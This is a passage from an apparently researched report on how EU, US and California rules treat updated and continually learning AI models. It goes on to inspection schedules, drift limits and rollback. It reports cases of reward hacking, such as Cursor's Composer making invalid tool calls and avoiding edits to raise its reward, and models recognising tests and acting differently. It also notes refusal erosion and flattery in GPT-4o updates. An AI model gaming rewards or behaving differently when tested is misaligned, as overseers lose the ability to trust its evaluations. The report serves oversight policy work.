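| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | No | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Yes | Depends on the plan, and on whether results shift between demographic groups |
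| The retailer changes the scoring formula and the cut-off in the settings | No | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which changes accuracy significantly | Yes | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

Much therefore depends on how the provider wrote the first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose its breadth strategically, since a broad assessment spares them repeat assessments later. An inspector would learn very little about future models from a plan that read only "we will retrain on recent applications". If the plan also set the largest acceptable drop in accuracy for each group of applicants, the inspector could check whether later models stayed within those limits.

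Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules, companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification didn't affect. This is sensible for a machine that has a new motor and an unchanged casing. With a neural network, nobody can reliably tell in advance which aspects a modification will leave unaffected, since training a model on insecure code can change its medical advice.

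An assessment can also become outdated without any change to the system it covers. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system on the ward uses those estimates to adjust how readily it raises an alarm. The first system's vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its approved plan allows. The ward system now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it on and may miss patients who are getting worse, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

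A customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and is responsible for the new assessment. Once the high-risk rules apply, a 2026 amendment will require the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access" for testing, unless that provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The amendment doesn't specify whether this access includes a model's activations, which a white-box inspection would need.

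### The dates, and systems already on the market

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The same amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It came into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for planned changes. In June 2026, when Schnurr was writing, the Commission was still preparing guidance on both.

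The Act will apply to systems that reach the market before these dates only after "significant changes in their designs". The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. According to the amendment's explanatory text, a provider can keep selling units of an old system as long as its design stays the same.

It isn't obvious whether retraining changes a system's design. If it doesn't, a recruitment tool released in November 2027 could receive new weights for years without a conformity assessment. If retraining does count as a design change, the provider has a reason not to repair a faulty model, because the repair would make the system subject to all the requirements. These systems also have no first assessment to compare later changes against.

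### One model for life

A separate part of the AI Act, in application since 2 August 2025, covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets that part. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

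Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the original provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle and doesn't create a new model, however much retraining it involves. On this reading, the six GPT-4o updates that OpenAI listed between August 2024 and April 2025 produced no new model.

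The provider does keep several duties when it updates:

- It must keep its technical documentation up to date, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.
- It must keep separate documentation up to date for companies that build the model into their own products.
- Its copyright policy continues to apply, and in some circumstances it must revise its public summary of the training data.
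- If the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most capable models, the provider must assess and reduce those risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of smaller models have to keep track of the total, because later training can bring it above this threshold. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

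For the most capable models, this continuous duty is stricter than the rule on substantial modification in one respect, because a provider can't avoid it by arguing that an update was small or planned. But it sets no point at which an old assessment expires, and outsiders see little of the result. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, including later updates to those models.

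The two parts of the Act can treat the same update in opposite ways. Under the general-purpose rules, a language model is still the same model after its provider retrains it. But if a company's recruitment system runs on that model, the update may be a substantial modification that requires a new conformity assessment. The company first has to find out about the update, and Schnurr finds little in the Act about how companies in the chain should notify one another of changes.

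### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when somebody other than the original provider changes a general-purpose model. This "downstream modifier" becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as an indicator, and presumes that the modifier is a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

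If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³, since the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose from 10²³ operations upwards.

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the training computation C of a typical large language model:

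C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Take the 6,000 examples of insecure code that Betley's team used to cause emergent misalignment, and suppose they average 300 tokens. That makes 1.8 million tokens. One pass through them with a model of 32 billion weights takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Training an adapter would take somewhat less compute. One example in the guidelines is a model trained on 18 trillion tokens. If the original 32-billion-weight model was trained on the same number, its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. On that assumption, the thresholds compare with the fine-tuning as follows.

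| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| A third of this original's training | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 million |
| Fallback for a model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 96,000 |
| Fallback for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 million |

The last row shows the scale for the most capable models, but it wouldn't apply to this original, which was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The fine-tuning run used far less computation than even the lowest threshold. The guidelines accept estimates of training computation that are off by up to 30%, and 30% of this original's training computation is three million times what the fine-tuning run used.

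The formula also shows what the rule measures. If the modifier retrains all the weights, P is the same on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

D(modification) > ⅓ × D(original).

So the modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means more than six trillion, whatever those tokens contain. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because it treats large and small models alike.

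### Would a lower threshold help?

The European Commission defends the high threshold in its published FAQ. Most people who fine-tune a model make minor changes, and the Commission wants them to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. The concern is reasonable, because people publish hundreds of derived models every day, and a threshold low enough to include the insecure-code run would include many of them.

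It would also include the control models that learned from secure code. They needed about as much computation as the misaligned ones, so no compute threshold can separate the two. Some harmful changes need no training. Deleting a model's refusal direction, for example, takes only a little arithmetic on its weights.

A lower threshold would not lead to many inspections either. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the modification, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. The modifier also has to evaluate the result for systemic risks, but only if the original model posed such risks. Most of the extra work would be paperwork for small companies and hobbyists.

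These points are good reasons not to lower the threshold, but weaker reasons to rely on computation. The Commission may well be right to expect a modification above a third to change a model significantly, but that doesn't mean a modification below a third leaves the model much as it was. Strictly, the guidelines leave room for such cases, because the legal test is whether the change is significant, and computation is only an indicator of that. Someone who removed the safeguards of a very capable model might meet that test with hardly any computation. But the Commission says in its answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third, so few are likely to come forward below that level.

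The original provider may be responsible for some fine-tuned models. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the guidelines don't settle which of them is modifying it, but suggest looking at who controls the weights, which is often the provider. If the provider counts as the modifier, the customer's version is part of the original model's life cycle, and for a model with systemic risk, the continuous duty to assess would cover that version too. This does not apply to weights that somebody has downloaded. But if the modified model is used in a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, the rules for those systems will apply from December 2027, however small the change.

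### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers the most developed alternative. In the United States, a manufacturer ordinarily needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, from December 2024, describes three parts of such a plan.

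| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will receive the same update |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria and deliver the update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how the protocol controls the risks |

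The impact assessment has to cover the changes in combination, so it addresses the problem that two adapters can pass separately and fail together.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows users how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart, so nurses without specialist training can take them. Its authorisation included a plan for future changes. For this type of device, FDA rules require the manufacturer to specify how it will test such changes and what results are acceptable.

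Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan allows retraining on images from new ultrasound machines as long as at least 90% of the resulting pictures are usable. A retrained model that reaches 92% can go to hospitals without another review, but one that reaches 88% can't be released under the plan. The plan doesn't cover extending the software to diagnose heart failure, whatever the test results.

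In principle, this system allows a model to keep learning after release. The guidance permits automatic updates, and updates that differ between hospitals or patients, if the plan describes them and the protocol can test them. The FDA thus approves a procedure and its limits without seeing the weights that the procedure will produce. Article 43(4) of the AI Act is similar, but the FDA itself reviews the plan, whereas most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own.

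The law also guards against one kind of gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare their device with the version the FDA reviewed, not the changed one.

The FDA's approach depends on knowing what to measure. Cardiologists can judge whether an image of the heart is usable, but a general chatbot has thousands of uses and no comparable test. A plan for GPT-4o in April 2025 would probably have listed the measures OpenAI already used, and the update that made the model flatter users did well on those. The approach suits a language model with one narrow job, such as summarising discharge letters, better than the general model it is built on.

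### California's "substantially modified version"

American states have begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU's guidelines, it expressly imposes new reporting duties after some updates by the original developer. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

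The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial. Each large developer sets its own threshold and has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides, so critics can compare the stated criteria with what the company does. The law requires only disclosure, so a developer can release a modified model as soon as the report is out, without a regulator's approval.

The count of 10²⁶ operations includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the law applies only to developers who use that much computation themselves, so somebody who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computation has no duties under it. California's threshold for downstream modifiers is in effect even higher than the EU's.

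### Triggers based on effect

If the amount of computation is a poor guide and a full assessment after every update is too expensive, regulators could look at what the update did. Schnurr proposes this for high-risk systems, in a paper for the think tank CERRE that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Under this proposal, an update would probably need a new assessment if it added functions that bring new or greater risks, or if it significantly changed how well the system does its job or properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. Regulators would quantify these criteria where possible.

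He also recommends cataloguing where changes occur, from fine-tuning and distillation to system prompts, input filters and human supervision, and listing which changes usually count and which don't. EU authorities already publish such worked examples for medical software. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate cybersecurity law, distinguishes routine software updates from substantial ones by whether they open a new way to attack the product or make a known attack more likely.

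Under an effect-based rule, someone has to measure an update's effect before knowing whether the rule applies. Testing thoroughly enough to rule out a significant change already involves much of the work of a reassessment, but a company that tests superficially may find no change and conclude that no reassessment is required. A workable rule would need to set a minimum test for every update, including those that look harmless. Comparing the old and new models' answers could serve as that test and would take little work, though current evidence suggests it would miss some important changes.

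Small updates can also add up to a substantial change. Schnurr wants to keep routine updates outside the rule so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems, but he suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether minor updates have together become substantial. He is cautious about this because of the cost. The case for such reviews is strong, however, because OpenAI's successive GPT-4o updates show how an undesirable trait can go undetected when a model is compared with its previous version. A review works only if the provider has kept the version it first assessed.

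The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to Schnurr, an A/B test inside an existing high-risk service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, which might have to be assessed before the test. A strict reading would discourage companies from releasing updates in stages.

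### Models that keep learning

All these rules assume that updates are separate events. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) considers what would happen if models learned permanently from their users. He calls his argument speculative because no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that did this.

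His first concern is deciding which models to regulate. Both the AI Act and SB 53 select models by training computation, as a rough measure of what they can do. If a model acquires new abilities in use, its computation at release becomes a less reliable measure of them. There could also be at least as many models as users, each with its own weights. An audit before release would examine the model they all started from, but a copy then used for a year in a pharmaceutical laboratory might contain much more knowledge of dangerous biology.

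The one-third rule would hardly ever apply to such a user. If the original model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the user's copy learns from a million tokens a day, the copy would need about 16,000 years to reach six trillion, a third of the original total. If the provider hosts the copies and controls their weights, the learning would probably count as part of the original model's life cycle, and the provider would stay responsible for it.

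Wilf-Townsend's second concern is liability. Suppose a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and couldn't easily have noticed. The developer knows most about such risks but no longer controls the weights. Today the leading laboratories have both the expertise and the control, which makes them convenient to regulate. That would change if models learned from their users. Wilf-Townsend also doubts that regulating companies' general safety practices instead of individual models would be enough, since those practices mostly concern what happens before release.

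He outlines several responses without choosing one. Regulators could require continuous monitoring, examine individual users' copies, or restrict how developers allow their models to change. Monitoring each copy would seriously intrude on privacy because it would involve watching what the user does with it. Limiting how models learn avoids that intrusion but could make the product less useful.

The AI Act's exemption for planned changes gives providers a reason to limit how much a model can learn. They can't describe in advance what millions of users will teach it, but they can specify how far it may change. The weight ranges that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues computed would suit this purpose, because a regulator could approve a range once and software could enforce it at every update. Such ranges don't yet exist for whole language models, so providers of these models would have to promise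 limits on measured behaviour instead, and measure it often enough to know when a model had crossed them.

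## Models that learn while in use: how often to inspect and when to roll back

At least one company, Cursor, already retrains a commercial language model while customers are using it. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, including its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company uses customers' reactions to update the model's weights and releases an improved version as often as every five hours. At that rate, Composer would go through about 1,750 versions a year, and more than 30 in the time it takes an inspector to write a report if the report takes a week.

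### The Composer loop

Composer gets most of its ability from conventional training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases, further training on text and code to improve the model's knowledge, then large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The loop with live users comes on top of this, and each round has five steps:

1. Customers use the current version, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
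2. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, the company's own benchmark of programming tasks, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The rounds are short because this kind of training works best on data produced by the current version of the model. Data from an older version makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

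Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, none of them concerns safety, and Cursor doesn't say how many rounds it took to achieve them.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an earlier loop that was even faster, with each round taking 1.5 to 2 hours. The model being retrained suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted those it made 28% more often.

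SpaceX, which had bought Cursor, renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

### What Composer learned to exploit

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Cursor describes two cases that arose in the live loop.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call earns 0 because Cursor discards the example. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

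In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky ones. The simplified reward that Cursor published for its suggestion model shows how this can happen. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

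0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does better to stay silent when p is below 25%. Cursor wants that from a tool that interrupts people as they type. It doesn't want a programming agent to avoid all the difficult edits. The company noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also easier to catch, because real customers complain when their work doesn't get done. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Their argument is plausible for code that fails to run, but less convincing for faults that customers like or can't see. ChatGPT's users gave good ratings to the flattering GPT-4o, and a programmer who is happy with a working but insecure program will also keep the model's edit.

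### Frequent checkpoints and learning without a pause

Each version of Composer still keeps the same weights for some hours, and Cursor tests it before release, so anyone with access could save a version and inspect it later. A model that learned continuously would change during use, so there would be no finished version to test.

As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model that learns while in use. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay from January, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably some way off. In June, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) still described current language models as "largely static" in *Position* and attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks makes a network worse at old ones. A company could train on live use without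 announcing it, so outsiders can't be certain. Assistants that remember their users don't count, since that memory can sit outside the weights.

If an inspection takes a month, a new version every five hours is about as hard to keep up with as continuous change. The number of separate models could be a bigger obstacle. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That would produce 263 million versions a year.

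### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford essay describes an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then starts to learn from its users.

In one scenario, CodeBot becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. The essay calls this unintended change "capability drift". It makes the report on CodeBot's dangerous abilities out of date.

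In another scenario, users push back when CodeBot refuses. Most are professionals with a good reason for asking, so giving in usually satisfies them, and over thousands of conversations the model learns to refuse less. This refusal erosion can happen without an attacker. If 95 of 100 people who push back are honest and five are not, all 100 are pleased when the model complies, so the reward doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

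CodeBot might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently. He was talking about training environments, where the model tries tricks to raise its reward, but a model that can make that distinction might also recognise a safety test.

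A model that learns from all its conversations also learns from the tests, so under continuous testing it may get better at passing them without getting any safer. A company that controls its training data can exclude test conversations from it, but an outside evaluator who tests through the public service has to trust the company to do so.

Cost is the other difficulty. Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually and suggests cheaper checks, such as probes. Another option is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's behaviour stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect it. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. The test still works after the laws change, because nobody has to specify the right answer in advance. Liu and colleagues, who developed in-cell learning, think the main drawback of learning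 after release is the loss of certification rather than the computing time.

### Drift limits, logs and separate components

The Oxford essay proposes that deployed models should stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and that leaving this range should automatically trigger a new evaluation. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned, separating stable components that hold safety behaviour from those that learn, and replacing a single approval with continuous certification. It describes none of these as fully developed.

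A drift limit requires a choice of what to measure. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide, since a small adapter misaligned Drake and Eberstadt's model more than full fine-tuning did. The ranges computed by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues are tied to behaviour but work only for small networks. For a language model, the operator has to measure behaviour directly. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this. Let g_t(x) be what version t does with request x, such as answer, decline, pass it to a person or carry out an action. The drift between two versions is then

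D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

the share of requests for which that choice changes. A positive D isn't a fault in itself, because an update may change choices for the better, but it shows which requests somebody should look at. The statistic can't detect a correct answer that has become a wrong one, since both count as answers, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

Logs help an operator find the cause of drift afterwards, but they can't prevent it. Separating the components may be less ambitious in practice than it sounds, since an operator could freeze the inspected model and let only an adapter learn. The learned part would then be easy to remove, but the safety training wouldn't be protected while the adapter was in place, because even a rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. Chan also cites research suggesting that skills depend on a broad foundation in the network,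 which would make it hard to isolate the safety-related ones.

### How long a fault lasts

Suppose that somebody inspects a model after every k updates and that each inspection catches a given fault with probability p. A fault that enters at a random moment waits k/2 updates on average for the first inspection. It takes 1/p inspections on average to catch it, so there are 1/p − 1 further waits of k updates each. The fault therefore lasts

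k/2 + k(1/p − 1) = k(1/p − 1/2)

updates on average.

With an update every five hours and an inspection every 30 days, there are k = 144 updates between inspections. If each inspection has a 50% chance of catching a fault, the fault lasts an average of 144 × 1.5 = 216 updates, or 45 days. The table gives the average in days for other cases.

| Time between inspections | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
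|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 7 days | 4.3 | 10.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 days | 18 | 45 | 285 |

A daily check that catches only one fault in ten ends a fault sooner, on average, than a monthly inspection that catches nine in ten. This favours cheap, frequent checks, such as probes or a comparison of answers. (The probes will go stale too, though Duan's realignment can often repair them without new labels.)

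But the formula assumes that every inspection is a new chance to catch the fault. A test with no prompt that triggers the fault will miss it every time. Dubiński's conditionally misaligned models passed the standard questions almost perfectly, and asking the same questions more often would have made no difference. *RADE* therefore recommends a permanent set of prompts for comparing versions and a fresh set that differs from what the system has seen before. Thorough inspections are still needed for faults that simpler checks can't detect at all.

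### The cost of false alarms

More frequent checks also raise more false alarms. Suppose the operator releases a new version every five hours and checks each one, the check raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and each alarm stops new releases for a day while somebody investigates. The operator would then get about 17 false alarms a year, and releases would be stopped roughly 5% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be about 70 a year, and releases would be stopped about a fifth of the time.

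If one update in 500 introduces a fault, the operator with the 1% rate sees about three real faults a year alongside the 17 false alarms, so roughly five alarms in six are false. The people handling them may stop taking them seriously.

Running many checks at once raises the chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags a harmless update is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

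A second test, run only after an alarm, can remove most false alarms. If it confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms, the operator is left with about two false alarms a year. The chance of catching a fault at each check falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the average fault lasts only about 15% longer. The second test works best if it is a different kind from the first, since similar tests tend to make the same mistakes.

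### Small losses that add up

As the GPT-4o updates showed, comparing each version only with the one before can miss gradual change. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and the operator blocks any update that lowers this rate by more than one percentage point. A hundred updates that each lower it by 0.2 points would all pass, but together they would lower it to 78%. A model that changes every five hours could reach that point in about three weeks. A test of 1,000 prompts couldn't reliably detect any single 0.2-point drop, because its margin of error is about 0.9 points when the refusal rate is near 98%.

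If the operator instead compares every version with the reference checkpoint and allows a total loss of three points, the loss passes that limit at the sixteenth update, a little over three days after the drift began.

The losses add up like this only if the updates keep pushing in the same direction. If each update randomly raised or lowered the refusal rate by 0.2 points, the typical change after 100 updates would be 0.2 × √100 = 2 points. A reward that favours pleasing users is worrying because it pushes the refusal rate the same way in every round.

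Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful because it shows which update caused a sudden change. The reference checkpoint will eventually need replacing, once the model has gained so many intended abilities that comparisons with it are hard to interpret. The operator should then inspect the new reference as thoroughly as the first and keep the old one, because otherwise the drift starts again from a worse position.

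### Thomson, measured from its starting point

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the information company Thomson Reuters turned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B into a model for law, tax and journalism. The researchers call their approach continual learning, but they trained the model in stages, not on live use. The first stage changed the values the model expresses on contested political topics and produced a version called Snowdon. Later stages added knowledge from 200 billion tokens of text, then trained the model on preferences and research tasks.

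Throughout, the researchers used a method called CapTrack to compare checkpoints with the model they had started from. *CapTrack* (2026) defines forgetting as any systematic drift from the base model that harms its abilities, default behaviour or reliability in following instructions. It reports on these three separately because an overall average can hide changes in each. To make repeated testing practical, the Thomson team used only about 10% to 15% of the examples in the underlying benchmarks and kept a fuller set of tests for the final assessment.

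The scores below are out of 100. Factuality measures how well a report's sources support its claims, and Terminal-Bench measures performance on command-line tasks.

| Test | Original Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, legal research | 85 | 71 | 83 |
| Factuality, tax research | 83 | 67 | 80 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial safety tests | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
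| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.8 | 24.2 | 28.5 |

Thomson beats Snowdon on all five tests but beats the original model on only one. Chen and colleagues correctly describe the rise in legal factuality from 71 to 83 as one of the largest improvements over Snowdon, but most of it made up for an earlier loss. Some of the remaining gaps may be chance, since the legal test had only 53 questions and the drop on Terminal-Bench amounts to about five of its 89 tasks. Across the general tests, the team found that more was preserved than lost, with some clear gains in writing and office work.

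The measured loss of safety also depended on the test. The researchers report that the Snowdon models' refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points after the first stage. On the adversarial tests, whose 11,167 cases also cover privacy and misleading requests, the small Snowdon lost only 1.5 points, but the large one scored 17 points below the original. An operator who tracked only refusals could miss a drop like that.

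### When developers promise to test again

Existing commitments assume that models change much more slowly than Composer does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies that AI companies publish. One of these companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, promises to evaluate its models throughout their life cycle and to write internal reports on the capabilities of its most advanced models at least every six months. G42 scored 50% for the frequency of its evaluations. The graders also wanted the frequency to depend on "effective computation", which takes into account better training methods as well as raw computing power. G42 scored zero on explaining how its evaluations allow for improvements made after the main training.

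A model updated every five hours would go through 876 versions in six months. If a developer inspected it only every six months, and each inspection had a 50% chance of catching a given fault, the fault would go undetected for nine months on average.

In the EU, companies that make general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Goemans and colleagues, the Code requires monitoring after a model reaches the market. They think such monitoring could help with models that learn in use, which might drift if malicious users feed them bad data or if they accidentally lose their safety training. How well it would work depends on how the models learn.

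Re-evaluating a model on a fixed schedule is simple, but it ignores how much the model has changed. A compute threshold, like the EU's one-third rule, can miss harmful changes because a short training run can do a lot of damage. A limit on measured drift is better suited to a model that changes every few hours. The operator would compare every version with the reference checkpoint on a quick test and order a full inspection when the difference crossed the limit. It should also set a maximum number of updates between full inspections, in case the quick test misses a fault.

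### Keeping checkpoints and a record of them

An operator can roll back only to a version it has kept. A model with 397 billion weights takes 794 GB at 16 bits per weight, so keeping all 1,750 versions from a year of five-hourly updates would take about 1.4 petabytes. The operator could instead keep every version from the past week, one a day for the rest of the past three months, and one a week for the rest of the year. That is about 156 checkpoints, or 124 terabytes, plus the reference checkpoint.

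A model that learns while in use also needs a record of how each version came about. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a record for a language model's external safety rules, which are stored in two small files. For every change it applies, the system saves a new version and logs the reason, evidence and test scores. If it rejects a change, it restores the earlier files byte for byte. A log for weights would need each checkpoint's hash, parent version, training data, reward function and test results.

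With this record, an operator can find which of 100 saved versions introduced a sudden fault in at most seven tests. The operator tests the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. This doesn't work for gradual drift, since no single update caused it.

### What rollback restores and what it loses

Rollback restores the inspected weights, so the findings about them apply again. It doesn't reset the stored memory, tool policies and workflows that *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as other influences on an AI system's behaviour. If a faulty version of an agent saved bad advice in its memory files, the restored version will read it. The operator has to restore or check these files too.

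Rolling back discards everything the model has learned since that checkpoint. After an average fault in the monthly example, the company loses 45 days of improvements. It still has the data from those days, but it can't simply retrain the old checkpoint on that data, because later versions of the model produced it. Cursor's researchers warn that training a model on another version's output is harder and more likely to change its behavior too much.

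A partial return is sometimes possible. When the second stage of training damaged Thomson's general abilities, the researchers mixed the new weights with the old ones:

θ_mixed = (1 − a)θ_old + aθ_new,

where a is between 0 and 1. Setting a to 0 is a full rollback. A suitable value recovered most of the lost general ability. After further training, the best results came from models that had trained hard on the new material and then kept a smaller share of the change, and these did better in both general and specialist tests than models trained more cautiously. The researchers were trying to recover abilities, though, and we don't know whether mixing would remove a harmful behaviour as reliably. The mixed model is also a new one, which nobody has inspected.

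Rollback can't undo what the faulty model has already done. Customers may have built its insecure code into their products, and people may have acted on its advice. If the company published the weights, other people still have copies. Other models may have learned from its answers, much as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins reached GPT-5.5 through training data.

Rolling back to an earlier version does not remove the cause of the problem. If Cursor had gone back to an earlier Composer but kept discarding broken tool calls, the model would probably have learned the same trick again. In both of its published cases, the company describes changing how it calculated the reward, not returning to an older version. An operator who rolls back should stop the training loop until it finds the cause.

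### When to go back

An operator usually has to decide before it knows whether an alarm is real. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one alarm in six is. Let h be the daily harm from a real fault and c the daily cost of running an older version. Going back first and investigating afterwards makes sense if

h/6 > c,

so if the harm would be more than six times the cost.

For a version released five hours ago, c is close to zero, because one round of training rarely improves a model much, so the operator can go back even on a doubtful alarm. If the last good version is 45 days old, c is much higher, and it may be better to confirm the fault first or repair the current version. Some faults, such as helping with weapons or trying to avoid oversight, are bad enough to justify going back at once, however old the last good version is. Operators should list these faults in advance, because warnings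 can be overridden when users like the new version, as happened in April 2025 when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite warnings from its own testers.
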